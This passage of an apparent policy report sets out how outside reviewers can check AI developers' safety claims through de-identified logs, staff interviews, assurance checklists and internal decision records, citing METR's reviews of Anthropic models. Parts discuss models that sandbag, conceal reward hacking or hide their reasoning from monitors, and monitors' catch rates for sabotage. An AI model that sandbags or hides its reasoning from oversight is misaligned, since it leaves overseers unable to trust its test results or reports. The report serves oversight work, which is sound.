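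| True count | One question | Twenty questions sharing the same ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,994 to 5,006 | 4,880 to 5,120 |
| 5 | −1 to 11 | −115 to 125 |

The noise is the same size whatever the true count, so it hardly affects counts of common events but can completely hide rare ones. Asking more questions makes this worse because each answer reveals a little more, so every answer needs more noise to keep the total disclosure within the privacy limit. Counting each user only once also hides persistence, since someone who tried 300 versions of a forbidden prompt counts the same as someone who tried one.

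Reviewers can partly solve the problem by counting across far more users. If one user in 50,000 misuses the model in a certain way, a sample of 250,000 users contains about five cases, which noise of 6 either way could hide. A sample of 100 million users would contain about 2,000 cases, and the same noise would not matter.

*Urania* (2025) introduced the first differentially private system for summarising conversations. The system outputs only keywords that several conversations share, so it would probably miss a new attack that only one person had discovered. *CALLIOPE* (2026) is a system for private analysis that does not use embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio uses to group similar text.

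### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

A reviewer who needs to read user conversations can ask for a de-identified sample. The largest known example comes from a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, which other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

In June 2025, Judge Sidney Stein required OpenAI to keep preserving ChatGPT logs, despite the company's objection that this endangered users' privacy, Law360 reports. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT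 creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang considered the logs relevant to the alleged copying, damages and OpenAI's fair use defence. She also called the sample small compared with the "tens of billions" of logs that OpenAI stored. She found that OpenAI had not shown why its own "exhaustive de-identification" and the court's confidentiality orders were inadequate to protect privacy. OpenAI (2025) filed an objection on 24 November. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein upheld both of Wang's orders on 5 January 2026.

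Critics were not reassured. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can trace much of almost any large "anonymized" dataset back to individuals. The problem is serious with chats, because someone's account of a divorce can identify them even if it names no one. But a court can punish a lawyer who tries to identify users or leaks their conversations. A contracted reviewer works under no court order, so the access agreement should prohibit re-identification and set a penalty for it.

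Wang was right not to let OpenAI choose the conversations. A search can find examples of copying or misuse, but estimating how common they are requires a sample of all use. A random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 400 cases of something that happens once in 50,000 conversations, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate of how often it happens.

After the publishers won the order, Сизов reports, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with so many redactions that, according to the publishers, the court found it unusable. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that an OpenAI engineer's testimony in April revealed a collection of about 78 million de-identified conversations that the company had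 assembled before the Times sued. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing its search tools for two years. These remain allegations. As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

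If the allegations are true, the publishers spent months negotiating for a dataset smaller than one OpenAI already had. A reviewer should therefore first ask what de-identified collections, search tools and classifiers the developer's own staff use.

### Secure rooms

In a secure room, the reviewer reads original conversations on the developer's equipment and takes away only notes or figures that somebody has checked for private information. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for its own staff. A small group of approved employees can read business customers' conversations that software has flagged for potential serious harm. Their tools prevent copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

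Letting an outside reviewer use the same tools would be a small technical change, but it would still count as disclosure, so the developer would need a lawful basis and contracts that allowed it. The reviewer could follow up strange cases and check a classifier's mistakes, but readers of the published report would have to trust the reviewer's description. Because reading conversations is slow, this method works best for checking samples from a larger automated count.

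### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets some researchers obtain data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without the company's invitation. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers apply through an online portal to a national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights. If the coordinator approves the request, the company must provide the data, but it can ask for changes if it doesn't have the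 data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

The process opened in October 2025 and began slowly. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected request so that later applicants can learn from it. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) describes a 19 May meeting with platforms to help launch the first requests. The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet received data, although a Commission official said the process was improving.

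Some of the delay is normal for a new system, but the design also causes problems. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out that applicants must request specific data without knowing what a platform collects. The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026) argues that platforms exploit this gap by offering only predefined datasets that are aggregated and anonymised. An AI company could likewise offer usage tables to a researcher who needs conversations.

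Article 40 now matters for AI because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the DSA has no separate category for AI platforms. The main duties begin four months after a company is notified of its designation, so ChatGPT's begin in December. Researchers could then ask for evidence about election misinformation or harm to teenagers. But an evaluator that OpenAI pays would struggle to meet the independence condition, and a study of agents sabotaging a company's code may not concern a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Applicants may also face delays, since nobody had received data in the first seven months, and OpenAI may have replaced the model they want to study by the time the conversations arrive.

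## Obtaining written assurances and interviewing staff

Staff know things about a safety case that logs and transcripts don't contain. An engineer may remember why the team abandoned a test, or that the team no longer trusts a certain dashboard. Reviewers can learn these things by asking the company for written answers and by interviewing staff.

A company is accountable for its written answers, but it chooses what to include. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty House Democrats, dated 29 October. According to the letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On 31 August, after the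 attack, OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Congress without mentioning these warnings. Anyone who had interviewed either employee would have known to ask about them.

### METR's assurance checklist

An assurance checklist is a list of factual assumptions that the reviewer asks the developer to confirm or deny in writing. METR used one in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and it requested a brief explanation with each answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish. The table paraphrases five of the assumptions.

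| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| No training aimed to silently reduce a capability relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy or AI research | Otherwise a low test score could understate what the model might do after further training |
| The model received no penalty for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour | Otherwise clean reasoning is weak evidence of good intentions |
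| Nobody saw the model sandbag at any point in training, and monitoring ran that should have caught it | Otherwise the test results may be too low |
| The model has no known abilities that depend on tools or settings METR did not have | Otherwise METR's own tests could miss the model's best performance |
| Anthropic knows nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's maximum dangerous capabilities | This covers whatever METR did not think to ask about |

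The assumption about sandbagging is the best drafted because it also requires that someone was looking for it. Several others concern only what the developer knows or has observed, so a developer that never looked could honestly confirm them. A reviewer can fix this by asking who checked each answer, what they examined and when.

METR also asked Anthropic to share its answers with its own employees. This safeguard takes little effort. An engineer who spots a mistake can correct it, and a deliberate lie becomes riskier when hundreds of colleagues can see it. But an employee who has read the official answer may repeat it in an interview, so reviewers who want both safeguards should interview staff before the company posts its answers.

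### How Anthropic came to correct an answer

Anthropic at first indicated on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later published information about such pressure on three of its models.

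The correction affected an important part of the safety case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It had also argued that the model was not learning to conceal reward hacking, because mentions of hacking in the reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the hacks that staff caught in its code. METR found this unconvincing, particularly given the pressure on the reasoning, which could have taught the model to omit its motives. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. The same correction could have changed the conclusion for a much more capable model.

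Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The first answer seems to have been based on what somebody believed, and METR's question prompted Anthropic to check it properly. Reviewers should therefore ask for the basis of every answer that their conclusion depends on, even those that sound right. But METR does not report verifying the new answer independently. A careless second check that found nothing would have given METR the same reassurance as a careful one.

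METR followed up on four other subjects, with mixed results. Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It also explained how it had estimated the increase between models in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

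The last question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, such as the model's system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report, and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks. That answer is narrower than the question, because it might not cover an employee's complaint that the system card was misleading if the complaint didn't allege a breach of the safety policy. Reviewers should compare the wording of each answer with the question and ask about any difference.

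### The single interview

METR also wanted to know whether employees who had not seen the company's answers would give the same ones. Anthropic posted an open call in its internal Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and it allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-on-one interviews. The official review began on 20 August, and by the time METR published it on 28 October, it had interviewed one person this way. It had spoken to other staff on calls, but mainly to obtain the company's answers rather than to check them.

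METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the employee's beliefs and the checklist, which is slightly reassuring. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows about a problem and would mention it, one interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of uncovering the problem, ten interviews have a 65% chance, and 22 have a 90% chance. A reviewer who chooses people based on their work can do better, but no single employee is likely to know about training, monitoring and testing in enough detail to check the whole list.

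An employee may also agree with the company because both have made the same mistake. An engineer who believed the training pressure was negligible would have confirmed Anthropic's first answer in good faith.

### Company-wide answers and staff surveys

For the Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, METR collected non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The information covered the capabilities of their best internal models, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly they were progressing. Collecting the same kinds of information from several companies helps a reviewer notice when one company's answer is vague or unusual. The public benefits less from this because METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

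Any company could also leave the exercise silently until it had approved the use of its information. A developer whose answers looked alarming could therefore have withdrawn without outsiders knowing why, or even that it had taken part. METR acknowledges this weakness and wants clearer disclosure standards in future. For Anthropic, METR could compare the company's information about its monitoring with the vulnerabilities that a METR employee had found by attacking the system. It had no such test for the other three companies.

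Companies can also survey their own staff and present the results as evidence. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In its May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as negative.

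A miscounted response can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague, and records all 20 answers as no. At 95% confidence, that result is still consistent with up to 14% of its researchers thinking the model could. If one of the 20 actually left the question blank, that person might have been the only one who would have said yes, and may have skipped the question because the answer was awkward.

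People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR pointed out from its own earlier research. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people have not necessarily become better at estimating the effect. Logs of completed work and controlled experiments would be better evidence of speed, and the survey could then focus on what staff use the model for and what they no longer check.

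METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

### Interview technique

If a developer states in writing that no grader ever saw the model's chain of thought, the reviewer should choose most of the people to interview about this. The code's history shows who wrote and changed each grader, and the duty rota shows who dealt with failures. Someone who has since moved to another team may speak more freely than the person now responsible. Volunteers are also useful, since they may include people the reviewer would not have thought of.

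The reviewer writes the main questions before the first interview and puts them to everyone in the same words. Otherwise differences between the answers may come from differences in the questions. For this claim they could be:

1. Which parts of training did you work on, and between which dates?
2. What happens to a transcript between the end of a run and the moment it receives a score?
3. Which text did each grader receive, and did that ever change?
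4. Did you see this yourself, or did somebody tell you?
5. Which record would show whether you are right, and who knows more about it than you do?

None of these questions reveals the company's answer. If the reviewer began by asking whether it was true that no grader had seen the reasoning, the easiest response for the employee would be to agree. Once the employee has finished, the reviewer can read out the company's statement and ask whether anything in it is wrong or missing.

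Reviewers should interview staff separately because witnesses influence one another's memories and willingness to speak. In a 2003 experiment by Gabbert, Memon and Allan, 71% of people who had discussed a filmed event with another witness later reported details they had learned only from the discussion. Colleagues will already have talked, so reviewers should also ask interviewees how they learned each piece of information.

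Then the reviewer compares the answers with the records. Suppose two engineers are sure that no grader saw the reasoning, but a third remembers that a formatting grader received the model's whole output for a few weeks in March. The code's history shows that it did, from 3 to 21 March. The two engineers were honestly mistaken, and a reviewer who relied on the majority would have been wrong too. The reviewer can now ask for the checkpoints from before and after those dates without revealing who remembered the change.

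### Pressures on witnesses

An employee may hold back even when the questions are good. Employees often like their colleagues, own shares in the company and expect to need a reference one day. Some will assume that a more senior person has already dealt with whatever worries them. Even an inspector with the power to compel answers depends on people to mention things that nobody asked about.

Employees are even less likely to speak candidly with a company lawyer in the room, though they may need advice on which details are trade secrets or subject to a court case. It would be better for the lawyer to brief the employee beforehand on which subjects are off limits, give the reviewer the same list and stay out of the interview. The employee could bring a personal lawyer or a trusted colleague instead.

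An open call for volunteers, like Anthropic's, may attract people who are proud of the company's safety work and put off those who fear their manager will notice. It could also attract people with a grievance. The reviewer can't easily tell how the sample is biased, so contacting other employees privately, as METR was free to do, is an important supplement.

Confidentiality is hard to maintain in a small team. If only three people understand a grader, quoting one of them anonymously will do little to hide who spoke. Reviewers can protect these people by using what they say to decide what to look for in the records, and publishing only what the records confirm.

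Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI requires Apollo to have OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before it publishes what an employee says. Mowshowitz quotes another term that lets Apollo tell the public if OpenAI declines to attest and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The requirement protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remark and encourages Apollo to look for better evidence. It works badly for things that left no record, such as a warning given in a meeting, because OpenAI then has to confirm an allegation against itself before Apollo can publish it.

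Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only one of the people at the meeting later spoke to Apollo, OpenAI will know who it was. Apollo should look for a record first. If there is none, it can check with the employee and then include the point in a longer list of facts for OpenAI to confirm.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have recent reasons to worry about talking to outsiders. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were dismissed around the start of October 2026, about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation.

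ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. One of OpenAI's research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

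The researchers tell it differently, and each was given a different reason.

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any.
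- Wang wrote that the reason was her access to an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes.

Constantin later described a report that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. If this is true, OpenAI has a fair point, because nobody can check afterwards what was shared in deleted messages, and an investigation into missing evidence should keep its own correspondence. But using disappearing messages does not show that anyone shared a secret, and the researchers deny doing so. METR declined to comment to NPR.

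Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule while doing what the job requires, especially if the rule is unclear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent. Whoever is right, other employees know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, but they do not know which conduct was considered unacceptable.

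The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and according to the memo, the company strongly agreed with their recommendations. Such rules could specify whom staff may contact at the review organisation, which subjects they may discuss and which messaging system they must use, and could require every message to be kept. An employee who followed the rules could use these messages as evidence, and so could OpenAI if somebody leaked information.

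### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. The two most relevant to frontier AI developers are California's SB 53, which regulates them specifically and has been in force since January 2026, and the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which applies through the national laws of member states. Neither was written with private reviewers in mind.

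| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, job applicants and contractors' staff, among others |
| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, to which the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules |
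| Recipient | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The company's internal channel or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public |
| Does a private reviewer count? | No | Generally not, unless the reviewer runs the company's internal channel |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A grader that penalised honest reasoning could undermine a whole safety case without clearly meeting that standard. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring chose recipients that the law recognises, but to be protected, they would also have needed a job the law covers and reasonable grounds to believe such a risk existed. SB 53 would not have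 protected them for telling METR the same thing.

The European directive covers more people and more subjects. It protects public disclosure when, for example, an authority has failed to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger, but this does not help much because a confidential conversation with a reviewer is not a public disclosure. The directive also lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint its reviewer, who would then have to keep the identity of any employee who reports a concern confidential and normally respond within three months. Employees in San Francisco might still be unable to rely on European law.

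Most people who speak to a reviewer do so with the developer's agreement, so they are not whistleblowers and need a promise from the developer more than they need a statute. Before each interview, the developer could give the employee a signed letter promising not to punish honest answers. The letter could also promise that any later accusation of breaking the rules will be made in writing, with details and a chance to reply.

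## Reading decision records and recorded dissent

Records made at the time of a decision can show what people knew then, rather than what they remember in interviews. A published safety case usually contains only the argument that prevailed, so a reader cannot tell whether staff agreed with it from the start or argued about it for weeks. Drafts, minutes and messages can show which risks the company knew about, who objected, who overruled them, and whether anyone changed the standard after seeing the results.

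Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts. The figure was 80% in a draft from three weeks earlier, and an engineer has commented that the new figure leaves out attacks spread over several sessions. There may be a good reason for leaving them out, but a reviewer who saw only the final version would not know to ask.

### Records to request

| Record | Questions |
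|---|---|
| Drafts of the risk report, with comments | Which claims became stronger or weaker? Which evidence disappeared? |
| Internal reviews | What could the reviewers see? Did the final report answer their objections or only reword the disputed passages? |
| Approval memo | Who signed it, when, and with which test results attached? Did they set conditions, and did anyone check them? |
| Board and committee minutes | What did members receive beforehand? Did anyone vote against the decision or ask for a delay? |
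| Earlier versions of thresholds and policies | Who proposed each change, and had they seen the results? |
| Messages about the decision | Did anyone raise an objection that is missing from the formal record? |

Messages are the most intrusive records to request, so the reviewer should ask only for those sent between the first test results and the approval, in channels where staff discussed the release.

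Putting the dates in order is often the most useful step. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 20% of a set of tasks. On 3 May a model solves 24%, on 5 May staff raise the limit to 30%, and on 9 May an executive approves the release. This sequence suggests that staff raised the limit to avoid the safeguards, but they may have discovered that some of the tasks were too easy. The reviewer should check whether staff looked as hard for faults in tests that gave reassuring results.

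Anthropic made a change with similar timing in May 2025. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change but not the discussion behind it. Internal records could show whether security staff had reported that they could not meet the original standard.

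### Testimony about OpenAI's safety board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board is an internal group that reviews new models before release. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Sam Altman told the company's directors in late 2022 that this group had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found that the group had approved only one.

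Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board evaluated it, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports. Microsoft had denied a similar claim when *The New York Times* asked about it in 2024, then confirmed it after the article appeared. Campbell said that the model was not a huge risk, but that she wanted the company to have safety processes that people knew it followed reliably. A reviewer could have found this gap without testimony by comparing the list of deployments with the safety board's approvals.

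Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a more serious allegation in the same case, a lawsuit by Elon Musk. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". AI Directory reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the safety board.

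This is one person's account of a conversation. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, so the verdict does not show who was right about the safety review. If OpenAI had required its lawyers to sign any exemption from review, Murati could have asked to see the document.

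The records behind Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 would also help. The directors who dismissed him said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI, summarizing the findings, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Toner has since said Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because inaccurate information about safety could have caused the breakdown of trust. But OpenAI published only a summary, which does not include the firm's assessment of the episodes involving the safety board.

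Court exhibits can mislead too, since each side chooses which documents to file. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against the company. In them, employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for Meta's AI chatbots. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. A reviewer with the whole file could judge which description was fairer.

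### Anthropic's published internal review

Anthropic has published dissent voluntarily. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) released the company's report on Claude Opus 4 together with reviews by METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the report's authors, says that the internal team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and analysed many of the results independently. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in the two reviews, and they published the disagreements instead of waiting for a consensus.

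This is much better than publishing only the final argument, but it leaves out how the argument changed. METR found 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier round, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version. Some of the later issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than the totals suggest. But Anthropic (2025) says that its edits after 20 August focused on clarifying the existing situation, not adding safeguards. The drop in issues therefore mostly reflects a better explanation of the risk, not a lower risk. A reviewer with the drafts could check whether Anthropic added evidence for each disputed claim or only worded it more carefully.

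METR also read a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. This probably saved time and pointed METR to weak arguments, but it makes the agreement between the two reviews less impressive. An outside reviewer should write down a first assessment before reading the internal one.

The published review also concerned a practice exercise. Anthropic's policy at the time did not require the sabotage report to justify using Opus 4, because the company had already ruled that the model fell below the relevant capability threshold. The stress-testing team wrote a separate report on the evidence for that ruling, which was the decision that mattered under the policy. Anthropic gave this report to METR but has not published it.

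Anthropic has continued to use these reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it received another draft from the stress-testing team and answers to more than two dozen questions. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. An AI reader could search far more messages than a person could, but a Claude model is a poor sole judge of a report on the risks of Claude models. In that risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk because of recent incidents, although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low". The discussion behind that change would show how Anthropic weighs formal arguments against unexpected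 events.

### Putting dissent in writing

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The company at first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). After NASA managers challenged this, Thiokol's managers conferred privately, reversed the recommendation and faxed NASA a signed approval that did not mention their engineers' continued opposition. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original recommendation nor the opposition. A reviewer who obtained only the signed approval would not have learned of the engineers' opposition either.

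The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures that make this kind of omission harder. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can decline to approve it and attach written reasons, which the signing manager must consider. If the agency has already taken a position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel, usually including someone the employee suggested, investigates and reports to a senior manager, who must decide in writing. The employee can appeal that decision.

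In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the second procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument and his appeal, but anyone can read his argument and the agency's response.

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR 10.70, requires the file for every significant decision to contain the recommendations of the individual employees responsible, including significant controversies or differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Anyone who has worked on the matter may add a signed memo. When the FDA approves a new drug, federal law also requires it to publish a summary of the disagreements within the review team.

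An AI developer could adopt the NRC's first procedure quite easily. Each release memo would include objections from staff who worked on the safety case, with a written answer from whoever made the decision. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn sent a letter about their concerns to its Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. A reviewer could ask whether those bodies discussed the letter and how they replied.

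### Whether disclosure makes people less candid

The main objection to giving reviewers these records is that people write less down when they expect outsiders to read it. Staff might keep the minutes bland and have the real discussion in person or over disappearing messages, which would leave both the reviewer and the company with a worse record.

Google's antitrust cases support this objection. Many of its employees' chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and exhibits showed staff turning off chat history when discussing sensitive subjects. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement may discourage written records less than the courts and regulators that Google's staff had to worry about.

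The Federal Reserve provides better evidence because researchers can compare what officials said before and after a rule change. In 1993, members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found that inexperienced members prepared more thoroughly and used more data, but also conformed more. They judged the overall effect positive.

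Some FDA officials dissent bluntly. In 2016 the head of the agency's drug centre approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of her reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior official, called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" in his appeal, which the FDA published with the approval documents. But in a 2006 survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, about 18% of the FDA scientists who replied said they had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or change technical information or conclusions. Only about a sixth of those surveyed replied, so the true share could be quite different. Some employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have also told their agency that formal dissent damaged their careers.

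The objection is therefore partly right, especially about requests for every message and early draft. Developers can reduce the problem by separating formal dissent from casual discussion and telling staff in advance who will read each. The Fed's five-year delay would be too long for AI models that last only months, but a reviewer can read a dissent immediately in confidence and leave publication until later.

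Legal privilege is a separate problem. In US lawsuits, a company can usually withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice from its lawyers. If it voluntarily shows them to a reviewer, a court may decide that it has waived that right. Some statutes preserve privilege when a company gives documents to a regulator, but those statutes do not cover disclosure to a private reviewer. However, privilege does not protect the underlying facts, and copying in a lawyer does not turn an engineer's warning into legal advice. The developer can remove the legal advice and list each document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and general subject, as companies already do in lawsuits.

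### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors at an AI developer check three levels: the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and security) and the company's governance. Governance audits would cover release approvals, the escalation of concerns and the power to override a safety rule.

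Decision records matter most at this level, which Gomez and colleagues expect to be the cheapest to audit. Checking approval procedures requires little specialised AI knowledge, and because the procedures change slowly, the findings stay current much longer than tests of a model. The leading developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an auditor could read the complete file on all three or four releases in a year. For each one, the auditor would confirm that the safety board met before deployment, that the approved version was the one released, and that the decision-makers had received every recorded objection.

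An internal auditor could also see material the developer would hesitate to show outsiders, with less risk of waiving legal privilege. An outside reviewer could then read the audit report and recheck a few of the files. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets the company choose the assessor.

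Anthropic's stress-testing team examines whether a safety argument is sound, while an internal auditor would also check whether the company followed its own rules. Neither is as independent as an outsider, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Outside reviewers should ask who can dismiss the head of internal audit. If the chief executive can do it alone, the auditor will find it hard to report that the chief executive skipped a safety review.

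## Testing whether records are complete and unaltered

A reviewer can read test transcripts and approval memos only if the developer kept them, and even extensive records can mislead if someone removed unfavorable parts. Data integrity means that records are complete, accurate, traceable to whoever made them and unaltered since. Drug regulators have checked data integrity for decades, and much of their method would work on AI tests. However, AI laws require developers to keep far fewer records than drug companies must keep.

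### What AI laws require developers to keep

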